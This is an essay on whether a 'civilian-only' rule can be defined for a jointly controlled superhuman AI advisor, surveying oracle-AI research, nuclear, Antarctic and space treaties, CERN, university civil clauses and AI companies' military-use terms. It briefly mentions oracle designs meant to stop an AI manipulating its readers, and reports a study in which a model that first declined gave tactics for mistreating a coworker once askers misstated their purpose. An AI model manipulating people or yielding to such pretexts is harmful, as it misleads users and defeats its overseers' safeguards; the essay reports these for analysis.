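# Can a civilian-only rule be defined for questions to a shared superhuman advisor?

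## The proposed rule and what a definition must do

Several writers on AI governance have proposed that states build and run the most capable AI systems together instead of racing each other to them. Any such project needs rules on what its members may use the system for. One such rule, familiar from nuclear energy and international laboratories, is to allow civilian uses and forbid military ones.

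The simplest case is a *shared advisor*, a hypothetical AI system that several states jointly control. It only answers questions, and it answers them far better than human experts. Under a *civilian-only rule*, member states may ask it civilian questions but not military ones. However, good advice on farming, physics or diplomacy also makes a state stronger, and its rivals will notice. It may not be possible to write the rule in terms that those rivals would interpret the same way.

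### An AI that only answers questions

AI researchers call this kind of question-answering system an oracle, a name that *Oracle AI*, a wiki article on the discussion site LessWrong, credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. A superintelligent system could steer the future towards its own, possibly flawed, goals, so the paper examines whether confining it to answers would help. It concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous. A related paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies*, contrasts the oracle with a "genie", which tries to carry out its owner's wishes, and a "sovereign", which acts on its own goals.

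An oracle still affects the world through its answers, and those effects can be large. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), which takes up Bostrom's distinction between question-answering systems and agents, gives the example of someone who asks for the price of a stock one week from now. The asker and others who know the answer trade on it, and their trades may move the price enough to make the forecast wrong, or to make it come true when it otherwise would not have. The paper focuses on the system's incentives, but a rival of the asker would have the more basic worry that the asker is trying to get rich. Even if an oracle only answers questions, a state that owns one can act on the answers through its ministries, factories and army. *Risks and mitigation strategies* acknowledges in passing that owners could put an oracle to selfish or destructive use.

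Most safeguards in this literature constrain the machine rather than the people who question it. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) describes two designs. A "counterfactual" oracle is rewarded only when nobody reads its output, so it gains nothing by steering its readers. A "low-bandwidth" oracle can choose only from a limited set of permissible answers. Both designs aim to stop an AI from manipulating people, and neither addresses one state using honest answers against another.

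Present systems may be close to this standard in mathematics. In September 2026, *A CERN for AI-assisted science?* (Koukoulopoulos, 2026) urged scientists to organise a response after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. How OpenAI obtained and released the solution is controversial. Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, made a broader claim in a post, writing that "Superintelligence is arriving" and that AI could soon outperform the best humans in nearly every field (reported in Common Dreams, *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*).

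### Plans for joint control

The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage makes the most explicit call for a joint civilian project in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. He wants a "CERN for AI", named after the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, which has its own civilian-only rule. Many countries and companies would pool their resources and run central AI infrastructure "for civilian rather than military purposes". They would first secure the chips and data centres, then work on safety, then scale AI well beyond human intelligence, and finally spread the benefits. That last stage includes remote access to the most capable system, perhaps with a cap on use, so that countries can solve their own problems. Governments would then start to send questions to something like a shared advisor.

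Brundage raises the military objection himself, and his answer begins "I'm not sure". He then offers three ideas. States could negotiate separate arms control agreements for weaker AI. The project's own technology could help police such agreements. Or the project might do military work after all, developing defensive capabilities and spreading them widely so that no attacker gains an edge in any region. The third idea would abandon the civilian-only rule, and none of them explains how to tell a civilian use from a military one. Brundage's definition therefore leaves "civilian" undefined, which is reasonable in a plan he presents as a sketch to provoke discussion.

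Related plans sort uses along other lines. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a single facility with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI, which member states would enforce by banning all training runs above a set amount of computing power. The facility would be exclusive, safety-focused, secure and collective; "civilian" is not among its four defining characteristics. Its scientists would check that a result poses no safety risk before releasing it, and all signatories would then share the benefits equitably. A cure for cancer, one of the authors' examples, passes that check easily. So might a better jet engine. (One of the three authors has since taken a harder line: Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence.)

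*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would develop or buy advanced AI and give member states access to it. Access could be a reward for countries that agree to restrict their own military AI. This restriction applies to what a state builds at home, so nobody has to classify the questions it asks. The paper does name the diffusion of dual-use technology as a main challenge for the Collaborative, because the most beneficial systems are general-purpose and may spread easily. Haydn Belfield's proposal, summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024), pairs a joint laboratory with a monitoring agency that would supervise the sharing of the laboratory's models. Its condition on states also concerns their own conduct, since they would have to commit to safe computing practices.

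### The model clause

A civilian-only rule could borrow its text from the nuclear energy field, where three institutions are relevant here. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, is an autonomous body within the United Nations system that promotes peaceful nuclear energy. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the IAEA also inspects states to verify that they are not building nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 commits states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspection, while affirming their right to peaceful nuclear technology. Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, runs a common nuclear market for its members and checks that nuclear material in their territory is used as declared.

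Article II of the IAEA Statute requires the agency to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its assistance "is not used in such a way as to further any military purpose". The NPT Briefing Book's *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) dates the text's approval to October 1956. Article III tells the agency to set up safeguards to the same end, and the things to be safeguarded include information as well as nuclear materials and equipment. Because the safeguards cover information, Article II is a natural model for a rule on a shared advisor, whose only product is information. A drafter could turn it into a civilian-only rule by replacing "assistance" with "answers".

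A rule that borrowed this wording would have the same problems. "Any military purpose" covers much more than nuclear weapons, including a navy's engines and an army's field hospitals. "Further" is wider still. A power station built with IAEA help may feed the same grid as a tank factory. The wording allows a strict reading, on which that help has furthered a military purpose, and a looser one, on which only direct use by the armed forces counts. "Used" refers to what happens after the help has arrived, which is awkward for an advisor that must decide beforehand whether to answer. "So far as it is able" requires effort but doesn't guarantee the result.

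### Eight questions

Behind these difficulties lies the fact that a great deal of useful technology is *dual-use*: it has both civilian and military applications. Wasil and colleagues group the nuclear, chemical and biological agreements and export controls together under this heading and place AI alongside them, and some analysts claim that AI's civilian and military uses cannot be separated at all. Advice varies more than that claim suggests. A member state might put any of these to a shared advisor:

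1. How can we raise wheat yields? A bigger harvest also feeds a country through a blockade.
2. How can we locate every ship in distress by satellite? A method that finds every drifting trawler will probably find warships.
3. How would we build a ship reactor that runs ten years without refuelling? It would suit an icebreaker, and a submarine.
4. What vaccine would work against this new virus? Troops need it as much as anyone, and a state that alone possesses it has less to fear from releasing the virus.
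5. What alloy would let turbine blades run hotter? Airliners and power stations would save fuel. Fighter engines would gain thrust.
6. What flaws are there in this hospital software? The hospital gets a repair list and an attacker gets a way in.
7. How can we make a battery with triple the energy density? Electric cars would benefit, and so would military drones.
8. What concession would our neighbour accept in the border negotiation? No technology comes into it, yet the answer could be worth territory.

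Most people would allow the wheat question but would want more detail before calling the reactor question harmless. Diplomacy is among the most civilian kinds of government work, yet the answer to the negotiation question works directly against another state, which may well co-own the advisor.

### Five ways to draw the line

Treaty negotiators, laboratories, export-control offices and AI companies have all had to separate civilian from military use. Their methods fall into five kinds of test, which they often combine. The reactor question shows how the tests differ.

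A *user test* sorts questions by who asks them or pays for the answer, so a transport ministry could ask about the reactor and a navy could not. A *content test* sorts questions by subject matter and technical detail, whoever asks, so the general physics of reactors would pass but a full core design might not.

A *purpose test* depends on what the asker intends to do with the answer, so the icebreaker passes and the submarine fails even if the two designs are identical. Its obvious weakness is that people can misstate their intentions, as Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) show in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*. They asked Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, for ways to make a coworker unhappy, and it declined. They then posed as someone who expected such treatment and wanted to be prepared, and it listed the tactics. A government could misstate its purpose in the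 same way.

A *quantity test* limits a measurable amount instead of judging purpose. The limit could be on kilograms of nuclear fuel or, for an advisor, on the number of questions per member or the computing time per question. The last, a *consequence test*, sorts questions by the expected effects of the answer. If a long-running reactor would shift the naval balance of power, a question about one fails, regardless of who asks or why.

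### What a definition must do

A civilian-only rule, whichever tests it uses, has to meet four requirements.

1. It sorts ordinary cases sensibly. Wheat gets through and torpedo guidance does not.
2. Rivals reading it reach the same verdict. They need not like the verdict, but if it changes with the reader then the members will fight over every important question.
3. The verdict can be given when the question is asked. Inspectors can sometimes recover misused fuel. Nobody can recover an answer.
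4. Permitted answers do not confer the advantage that the rule is meant to withhold.

The first three requirements concern whether the rule is definable, and the fourth concerns whether it is effective. A rule can meet one standard and fail the other. A ban on every question containing the word "weapon" would give one clear verdict immediately, but it would turn away a historian and admit a general who used a synonym. A ban on every answer that could strengthen any state would withhold the advantage, but the advisor could then answer almost no questions.

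The fourth requirement must also specify which kind of advantage it is meant to prevent. An answer that strengthens all members equally is a failure if the aim is to keep military power from growing anywhere, but harmless if the aim is to keep any member from gaining on the others. Under the second aim, much depends on who hears the answer.

Mattsson and colleagues quantify this second version. In one of their games, a treasure lies in one of two places and two players each choose where to look. If only one player picks the right place, that player gets 1 and the other gets nothing. Otherwise, each gets a half. With no advice, each can expect a half. If an AI tells only one player where the treasure is, that player's expectation rises to three quarters. If it tells both, each can again expect a half, so publishing the answer removes the advantage in this game.

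The paper's main theorem covers contests between a defender and an attacker whose interests are exactly opposed, where the attacker can calculate at least as well as the defender and both can read the AI's advice. In these contests, advice that always lets the defender work out her best strategy also always lets the attacker work out his. This is because her best strategy identifies the moves he should consider, and he can find the right mixture of those moves by solving linear equations. So an advisor cannot always give full public help to the side that is only protecting itself without also helping the other side. Partial help can be an exception, and the paper includes a game in which revealing selected facts helps the defender but full disclosure does not.

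The paper assumes pure conflict because this allows help and harm to be defined exactly, and it does not claim that most real dealings are like that. States trade with their rivals as well as arming against them. They are also less evenly matched than two treasure hunters. Even if the battery design is published to every member, the one with the largest factories will gain the most from it.

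## What "peaceful purposes" came to mean in Antarctica and outer space

The simplest civilian-only rule is a purpose test that allows questions asked for peaceful purposes and leaves "peaceful" undefined. Two Cold War treaties, on Antarctica and outer space, contain a clause of this kind. The Antarctic clause has a strong inspection system behind it and a fairly good record, but the space clause has never stopped anyone from launching a spy satellite.

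### Soldiers and antennas in Antarctica

Twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959. In the United Nations text, Article I reserves the continent for "peaceful purposes only" and prohibits "any measures of a military nature", such as building bases and fortifications, holding manoeuvres, and testing weapons. The article's second paragraph lets states use military personnel and equipment for scientific research or any other peaceful purpose. Whether an activity is allowed therefore depends on its purpose rather than on who carries it out. An air force may, for example, fly biologists to the ice to do research.

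The three examples do not define "peaceful purposes". William Muntean, a former US State Department official, argues in CSIS's *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action* (2024) that "measures of a military nature" are only one way of breaking the rule, so an act might be non-peaceful without being military. But Article I does not include anything like the IAEA's stricter ban on "furthering" a military purpose, so polar research that happens to help an army at home is not an obvious breach.

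Article VII enforces the treaty by letting certain parties inspect any station, ship, aircraft or piece of equipment in Antarctica without warning, and by requiring all parties to give advance notice of their expeditions and any military personnel or equipment. Muntean counts 60 inspections between 1961 and early 2024. Parties have been less diligent about reporting. Only 10 of the 29 consultative parties, the members that take part in decisions, had filed an annual report in each of the previous ten years. China filed none between 2017 and 2022. Hardly any parties report their military personnel and equipment.

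In 2020, Muntean led a US inspection of Italian and South Korean stations and a Chinese one, later named Qinling, that was still under construction. His team had access to every part of each station and found no weapons, explosives or military equipment. It found military personnel at the Italian and South Korean stations, which Article I allows, and reported no violations.

Even so, Qinling, which opened in February 2024, has attracted far more suspicion than its neighbours. China plans to install satellite antennas there that could serve civilian research or military intelligence, according to Funaiole's *China Makes Progress on Its Fifth Antarctic Research Station*. An inspector can't tell from a photograph of an antenna who will use the data. According to an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, a ground station at Qinling would slightly improve the accuracy of China's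 maritime reconnaissance satellites but would still be acceptable under the treaty, since researchers and supply crews need accurate positions too. Another Lowy Institute article suggests that Antarctic sites may matter less than they did, because BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system, has gained ground stations in Africa and South America. Strategic Analysis Australia's *Why we should pay attention to China's Antarctic moves* cites the polar analyst Elizabeth Buchanan, who argues that the American, European and Russian navigation systems rely on Antarctica as well.

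The argument continued through 2026. In April, La República's *China desafía a EE.UU. con sus cinco bases científicas y una ley* (2026) reported experts' warnings about covert satellite monitoring, along with Beijing's statement that its projects promote peace and sustainable development. The Soufan Center (2026) listed signals intelligence among Antarctica's potential uses and expected China to add another seasonal station, probably in 2027. OSW's *Krill, space and the race for the seventh continent* (2026) described China's research facilities as important to its space rivalry with the United States. The warnings about monitoring and signals intelligence concern what the equipment could do, which is not enough to establish a breach under a test based on purpose.

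A Russian case from the same year has no military element but shows more clearly how people argue about purpose. The treaty's environmental protocol bans prospecting for oil and gas but allows seismic surveys for science. Daily Maverick's *Drunk Bond villain, no passport?* (2026) found that Russia had reported seismic, magnetic and gravity surveys off an unclaimed stretch of coast, in a document on its "scientific research". The newspaper suspects prospecting because the ship belongs to a state mineral explorer whose subsidiary has linked the same methods to oil and gas in that sector, and because the ship's tracking signal placed it in the Baltic at the time. This evidence comes from the owner's business, its earlier statements and the apparent concealment, rather than from the survey itself. The members of a shared advisor could look for similar clues about whoever had asked a question,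 but they would usually find them after the advisor had answered.

If the parties still disagree, nobody has the authority to settle the matter for them. NTI's *Antarctic Treaty* notes that no administrative body oversees the treaty's implementation. The parties can negotiate or go to arbitration, but they can take the dispute to the International Court of Justice only if every party to it consents.

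### The gap in the Outer Space Treaty

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 uses similar language but applies it only to the Moon and other celestial bodies. The second paragraph of Article IV, which NTI's *Outer Space Treaty* reproduces, reserves them "exclusively for peaceful purposes". It bans military bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres there but, as in Antarctica, allows military personnel to do science. The first paragraph bars states from putting nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction into orbit, installing them on celestial bodies or stationing them anywhere else in space.

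Satellites orbit in the space between these bodies, where only the paragraph on weapons of mass destruction applies. That paragraph doesn't prohibit conventional weapons or military cameras in orbit. Some lawyers have tried to restrict these uses through other articles, such as Article I's requirement that states explore space for the benefit of all countries. Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements* objects that this would impose duties beyond the terms of Article IV. Some analysts go further and read the treaty's many references to peace as a ban on all weapons in space, according to Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance*.

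The negotiators left the gap on purpose. Hobe (2015) recounts in *The Meaning of Peaceful Purposes in Article IV* that India proposed extending the "exclusively for peaceful purposes" clause to all of outer space. The proposal failed because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union wanted a final definition that might restrict its future activities. Both wanted to be free to use reconnaissance satellites and intercontinental missiles, which pass through space on the way to their targets.

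### "Non-military" or "non-aggressive"

Two readings of "peaceful" have competed ever since. On the *non-military reading*, it excludes all military activities, including defensive ones. On the *non-aggressive reading*, it excludes only the threat or use of force that the United Nations Charter already forbids, so armed forces may use space to defend their countries.

The United States has held both the non-military and the non-aggressive readings of "peaceful". In the late 1950s President Eisenhower proposed to the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, that their countries use space only for peaceful purposes, and American diplomats at the UN treated "peaceful" as the opposite of "military". Yet Hobe finds that the United States was already describing reconnaissance satellites as peaceful in 1955 and had begun to adopt the non-aggressive reading by the end of the decade. Colonel Terrill, a historian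 of the US Air Force's part in space law, describes an administration that didn't mind coming second into orbit as long as everyone accepted the free passage of satellites. The Soviet Union publicly endorsed the non-military reading while using satellites for military work under the guise of scientific research.

Other states argued for decades that "peaceful" meant "non-military". UNIDIR's *Prevention of an Arms Race in Outer Space* (1991), a guide from the UN's disarmament research institute, records that India defended this reading at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in 1989, and Egypt did so in 1990. India claimed that most delegates who addressed the point in the treaty negotiations had understood the word this way. But by 2015, Hobe listed India with the United States and China as open supporters of the non-aggressive reading, and Russia as an implicit supporter.

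One argument for the non-military reading is that in ordinary language "peaceful" suggests friendliness more than the absence of an attack. A 1977 convention against the military use of environmental modification, such as changing the weather, also contrasts peaceful with military uses. Persoz (2023) adds the objection that equating "peaceful" with the Charter's ban on force leaves the principle with no content of its own. This objection is strong because the Charter already applies in space, so on the non-aggressive reading the clause forbids nothing new. That reading would also make it odd to permit soldiers to do research on the Moon, since a ban on aggression alone would never have excluded them.

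Defenders of the non-aggressive reading reply that the Charter permits self-defence, and that some threats can only be countered from space. They can also cite the drafting history, since the negotiators knew about military satellites and rejected India's amendment. In 1989 Chile reported a more practical argument, that lawyers would struggle to separate military from non-military uses of space. The most important argument rests on the parties' later practice, which, under the customary rules for interpreting treaties, counts as evidence of what they agreed. Hobe thinks that on this evidence the non-aggressive reading has won, though he allows that one may regret it.

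### How satellites settled the practice

In the early 1960s, the meaning of "peaceful purposes" in space was still unsettled. *NSC Action 2454*, a US National Security Council paper from that period, found no authoritative ruling on observation satellites. It conceded that opponents could argue "with considerable appeal" for banning satellite reconnaissance as non-peaceful, but said there were also strong arguments against a ban. It predicted that lawyers would rely on analogies and on whatever practice emerged.

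In 1991 the space lawyer Ivan Vlasic listed the military activities in space that states generally considered lawful. His list, which Hobe reproduces, includes communication, navigation, photographic reconnaissance, the interception of signals, and ocean surveillance to locate and track warships. No conference ever approved the list. These uses became accepted because governments kept launching satellites and other governments got used to them. Hobe notes that nobody questioned the legality even of the anti-satellite tests of the 1980s. The US Space Force still acknowledges in its 2020 doctrine that the use of space is for peaceful purposes, as the defence website War on the Rocks points out. An armed service can consistently say this if "peaceful" means "non-aggressive".

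The non-aggressive reading is generally accepted, but that doesn't make it easy to apply. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Surveillance from Space*, written during the Cold War, describes how the superpowers argued about the same satellites. The United States claimed a right to watch for preparations for war in a closed society, and called its satellites defensive. The Soviet Union answered that it would never start a war, so any system for watching it must serve an attack and was therefore aggressive. Each government judged whether the satellites were aggressive by its own view of who might start a war.

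In UNIDIR's summary of the non-military reading, reconnaissance satellites might escape the ban if an international agency controlled them. Joint control could then make an otherwise military activity acceptable, perhaps because no single state would have the pictures to itself. By analogy, members might let a shared advisor answer "Is anyone massing troops on this border?" if everyone heard the answer, but the analogy fails if one member can ask in private.

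### Partners who judge for themselves

The partners in the International Space Station needed a rule for a shared facility whose owners might disagree about what counts as peaceful. Their 1988 and 1998 agreements devote the station to peaceful purposes, again without defining the term, but let the partner that provides a module decide whether a proposed use of it is peaceful. Lawyers call this a *self-judging clause*, because the state bound by the obligation also decides whether it is complying.

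The clause has the advantage of settling whether an activity is peaceful before it starts, without any partner having to persuade the others. A government that reads "peaceful" as non-military can run its own laboratory that way while its neighbour reads it as non-aggressive. This works partly because different partners own different parts of the station. A shared advisor could imitate it by giving each member a share of the computing time and letting it classify its own questions. But the rule would do very little for a rival worried about those questions. Each member could ask anything it was willing to call peaceful, restrained only by having to declare a purpose and by the risk that a false declaration might embarrass it later.

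The European Space Agency (ESA) shows how far a reading can move when the members judge collectively. Article II of its 1975 convention limits it to "exclusively peaceful purposes". Hobe observed in 2015 that ESA had somewhat diluted its earlier, strictly non-military interpretation. The change has since become official policy:

- In June 2025, ESA (2025) announced that its council had cleared the way for a programme called European Resilience from Space, which would use satellites for "resilience and security purposes".
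- That autumn ESA's director general, Josef Aschbacher, said that the convention needed no amendment because members now interpret "peaceful purposes" to include defence. Space4Peace's *European Space Agency launches into defence with military satellite plan* quotes him as saying that the best proof was their request for a programme.
- In November ministers approved €1.35 billion over three years, ESA's first funding for an initiative to support defence, according to Breaking Defense's *ESA leaders greenlight $1.6 billion for new 'non-aggressive' space security initiative* (2025). The mandate covers "non-aggressive defence purposes".
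- In January 2026 ESA announced the head of a new directorate whose work is to follow the security and defence priorities of its members.

ESA denies that it has changed its interpretation. It told Parsonson, in *What does "exclusively peaceful" really mean?*, that it and its members have consistently understood the phrase to prohibit only aggressive activities. Sarah Madden, a space lawyer he interviewed, says that ESA stayed out of security and defence in its early years and has taken the broader view for at least two decades. ESA's account is possible, since an agency can decline defence work without believing that its convention forbids it, but it is hard to reconcile with Hobe's. In any case, members changed what the existing wording permitted by paying for a programme, without having to vote for new wording.

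This worked because ESA's members are mostly allies who want the same satellites. The owners of a shared advisor might include the states those satellites monitor, and they would be less likely to gradually agree on a looser reading.

Outsiders also judge for themselves whether a system is civilian. Parsonson relays a report that two Russian spacecraft had shadowed 17 European satellites, apparently to intercept signals. He also describes a Hezbollah missile strike on a ground station in Israel that SES, a Luxembourg satellite company, owned and ran as a commercial facility. Hezbollah reportedly identified the station as part of the Israeli army's cyber defence and communications division. Starlink, the satellite internet network of the American company SpaceX, has had similar trouble separating defence from offence. SpaceX's founder, Elon Musk, has said that Starlink's terms allow communications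 for defence infrastructure but no offensive military use. Ukrainian forces have used Starlink for drone operations, and Russia has tried to jam it.

### The question about ships in distress

One of the eight sample questions for a shared advisor was how to locate every ship in distress by satellite. Several versions of this question show where the two readings of "peaceful purposes" agree and differ.

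| Who asks, and for what | Non-military reading | Non-aggressive reading |
|---|---|---|
| A coastguard wants to find ships in distress | Allowed | Allowed |
| A navy wants to find ships in distress | Allowed, if the Antarctic exception for soldiers doing peaceful work carries over | Allowed |
| A navy wants to track foreign warships for defence | Refused | Allowed |
| A navy wants to track foreign warships for a surprise attack | Refused | Refused |

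Both columns are clear enough to apply once the purpose is known, and they conflict only over tracking warships for defence. Unfortunately, the answer given to the coastguard may be all the navy needs. A state that holds the non-military reading would have to refuse a rescue question or accept that its rival's fleet will probably benefit. It could narrow the question to a method that finds only ships transmitting a distress beacon. Such a method would save many crews and be little help in finding a warship that keeps silent. But it would also miss a trawler whose beacon has failed, and finding such boats was part of the reason for asking.

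The members would also have to agree on which column binds them and write that reading into their rule. If the rule said only "peaceful", a government with Egypt's view in 1990 and one with the American view could each explain both readings accurately and still disagree about what they had signed. India's amendment failed because the two strongest parties preferred not to commit themselves, and a state that expects to get the most military value from the advisor has the same reason to object. If the members did agree on the non-aggressive reading, the advisor would answer the navy's question about tracking warships, so "civilian-only" would be the wrong name for the rule.

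## Civilian-only rules in shared laboratories and in AI companies' terms

Members that cannot agree on what "peaceful" means could look at who is asking instead. International laboratories have done this since the 1950s. They exclude military institutions and also require each partner to pledge by contract not to put the results to military use. AI companies also rely on pledges, but several now supply armed forces, so their terms forbid particular military uses rather than all military work, as they once did.

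### How CERN chooses its partners

Under its 1954 convention, CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements". In *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues, 2025), a collection by scientists who want to keep such rules, the physicist John Ellis describes how CERN applies this one. He suggests that the French text is clearer. It commits CERN to refrain from any activity "à fins militaires" (for military purposes). The English wording seems to refer to work for a military customer, while the French covers any work with a military aim, whoever pays for it. Neither version clearly covers civilian work that an army later finds useful, and the same is true of the Antarctic Treaty.

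CERN enforces the rule largely by refusing partners. Ellis once accompanied a director-general on a visit to a research group abroad, where talks about collaboration ended after the hosts revealed that they worked on military lasers. CERN also turned down an institute that had approached it, because checks showed that the institute worked on ballistic missiles. In both cases the prospective partner's other work was enough to rule it out, whatever the joint project would have been.

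An institute that does both military and civilian research can still collaborate with CERN if it keeps the two apart. Some institutes have a fence across the campus, with the military groups on one side and CERN's collaborators on the other. A fence can separate people and equipment, but it does little to stop people from sharing an answer. If a transport ministry asked the shared advisor to design a ship reactor that runs for ten years, an official could forward the design to the navy the same afternoon.

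CERN relies on pledges to guard against forwarding. Non-member countries sign cooperation agreements that limit them to non-military use of the results, and the memoranda for individual experiments contain similar wording. But about 12,000 outside researchers from more than 100 countries do most of the work on CERN's projects, and Ellis admits that it is difficult to monitor whether all of them respect its peaceful mission.

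Weak monitoring matters less at CERN because the convention also requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. An army can read the papers, but so can its rivals, so nobody gets a head start, as in the treasure game. A partner that has signed the pledge may not use a published result for military purposes, although a stranger who downloads the paper may. A shared advisor could also have a duty to publish. That would suit the question about wheat, but no member would want the world to read about the flaws in its hospital software or the concession that its neighbour might accept.

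The rule is also easier to keep at CERN because of what the laboratory studies. CERN's convention limits it to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character" and closely related work, and none of the eight sample questions is about particle physics. CERN has extended the rule to artificial intelligence, which people there may use only for non-military purposes. This may be the closest thing to a civilian-only rule for AI now in force, but it binds people who mostly want to do particle physics, and it would be much harder to apply to governments that want better turbine blades.

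A user test can also become a test of nationality. CERN has hosted teams from India and Pakistan, and from Iran and the United States. But after Russia invaded Ukraine, CERN's council decided not to renew its agreements with Russian and Belarusian institutes when they expired in 2024. The reason was the war rather than the physicists' work. Members of a shared advisor would have to decide whether a government that starts a war may keep asking civilian questions, such as questions about wheat.

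CERN did continue a restricted cooperation with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) in Dubna, near Moscow. Like CERN, JINR is an international organisation. It declares that people may use its results "only for peaceful purposes for the benefit of the whole of mankind". This rule restricts the purposes for which people use the results after they leave the institute, when JINR has little control over them. Like the Outer Space Treaty, it doesn't define "peaceful". JINR's international status seems to have mattered more to CERN's decision than its promise about results.

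### Civil clauses and the governments above them

In Germany, more than 70 universities and research institutions have a *civil clause*, a commitment to work only for civilian and peaceful ends. The occupying forces imposed the first one in 1946, when they banned military research at the Technical University of Berlin, which had taken part in the V2 rocket programme. The university's senate reaffirmed the ban in 1991. Most later clauses came out of long debates among staff and students.

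Most of these clauses are an institution's own declaration, so the institution also has to interpret them. Their defenders concede that a clause cannot stop civilian research from having military relevance, and hope only that it makes military research harder to start. A joint committee of Germany's main research funder and the national academy considers the clauses insufficient for dual-use problems, and warns that some may conflict with the constitutional freedom of research. It prefers ethics commissions that advise researchers on difficult cases. The committee starts from who the partner is and condemns explicit collaboration with arms companies, but it makes an exception for a good purpose, accepting military research into clearing up after wars, such as removing land mines.

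Japan's dispute was about who funds research. In 1950 the Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's scientists, vowed never to engage in research for war. In 2015 the defence ministry funded university projects for the first time, choosing those that might lead to defence equipment. The council reaffirmed its vow in 2017. It objected to the government's intervention in research and called for more money in civilian fields, where scientists work autonomously and publish freely. A test based on the source of funding is easy to apply because a grant has a named funder, but it is also easy to get around if a civilian ministry funds the same project and the armed forces read the results.

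The Catholic University of Louvain, in Belgium, combines a user test with a content test. Since December 2024 it has reviewed its international collaborations, and it reportedly stops those that have dual-use potential and involve a partner in a country with a poor record on human rights or international law. Its list of such countries includes Iran, Israel and Russia. A shared advisor could use the same method, but countries on any such list might be among the advisor's owners.

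In June 2024 the directors of DESY, a physics laboratory in Hamburg, opened a discussion on whether its restriction to civilian research was still appropriate. Opponents of a change launched a petition. One of them, the DESY physicist Alexander Glazov, points out that Russia contributed about 27 per cent of the construction costs of the European X-ray laser that DESY operates. He doubts that foreign partners would pay for such machines at a laboratory that did military work, and fears that military research could make DESY a legitimate target in the middle of a large city. A commission of experts that advises the German government, however, has proposed ending the separation between civilian and military research so that each can benefit from the other's results.

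A university's clause also depends on the government above it. In 2024 Bavaria passed a law that pushes universities to cooperate with the army and bans civil clauses. Flanders, in Belgium, effectively prohibited government funding for military research at civilian institutions from the 1990s, but in 2018 it narrowed the ban to the development of offensive weapons. The members of a shared advisor would have no government above them to repeal their rule, but they could repeal it themselves or, as at the European Space Agency, start paying for something it used to exclude.

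The European Union applies a purpose test in its main research programme, Horizon Europe, where projects must focus exclusively on civil applications. A defence company can take part if its project is civilian. Some Spanish universities have worked on EU-funded projects with arms manufacturers such as Israel Aerospace Industries, and students protested when journalists reported it. A user test would have excluded these manufacturers but might also have prevented useful civilian projects.

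The EU has also begun to loosen its limit. In January 2024 the European Commission called for more research with both civilian and military objectives. In its defence white paper of March 2025, it went further and said that the European Innovation Council, a part of Horizon Europe that backs new companies, would invest in dual-use technologies. According to Altmann and colleagues, the Commission has complained that money reserved for civilian research can't be used for anything else. Germany's university rectors worry instead that civilian money will be diverted to military projects.

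### What AI companies stopped forbidding

Several AI companies once had something close to a civilian-only rule. OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company deleted the phrase. The terms for Llama models also prohibited military use, but in November 2024 Meta made an exception for American defence agencies and their contractors. In February 2025 Google dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms.

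OpenAI's current principles for national security work show how specific limits can replace a general ban. OpenAI will not support mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgment, or uses that evade the law or oversight. It does not rule out offensive military operations. It refuses to separate offence from defence because, as the superpowers found with their satellites, the same capability can count as either, depending on its purpose, context and intended effects.

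OpenAI also applies a user test, since it gives priority to the United States and to allies with democratic institutions. It expects its principles to become clearer as decisions accumulate, as in case law. But courts usually publish their precedents, while OpenAI promises to share its own only within the company, subject to security obligations. If a shared advisor's staff kept their precedents private, a rival could not predict their next decision from the rule alone.

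### Two exclusions within military use

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the best-documented fight over an AI company's terms. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and the terms for military customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The dispute was therefore not about whether an army may use AI.

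In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on the mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened to designate it a supply chain risk if it refused, a label normally reserved for companies tied to foreign adversaries, or perhaps to use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services. Anthropic refused, and he designated it a supply chain risk.

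Anthropic defended the exclusions by arguing that Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the military makes military decisions. He described the exclusions as covering "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

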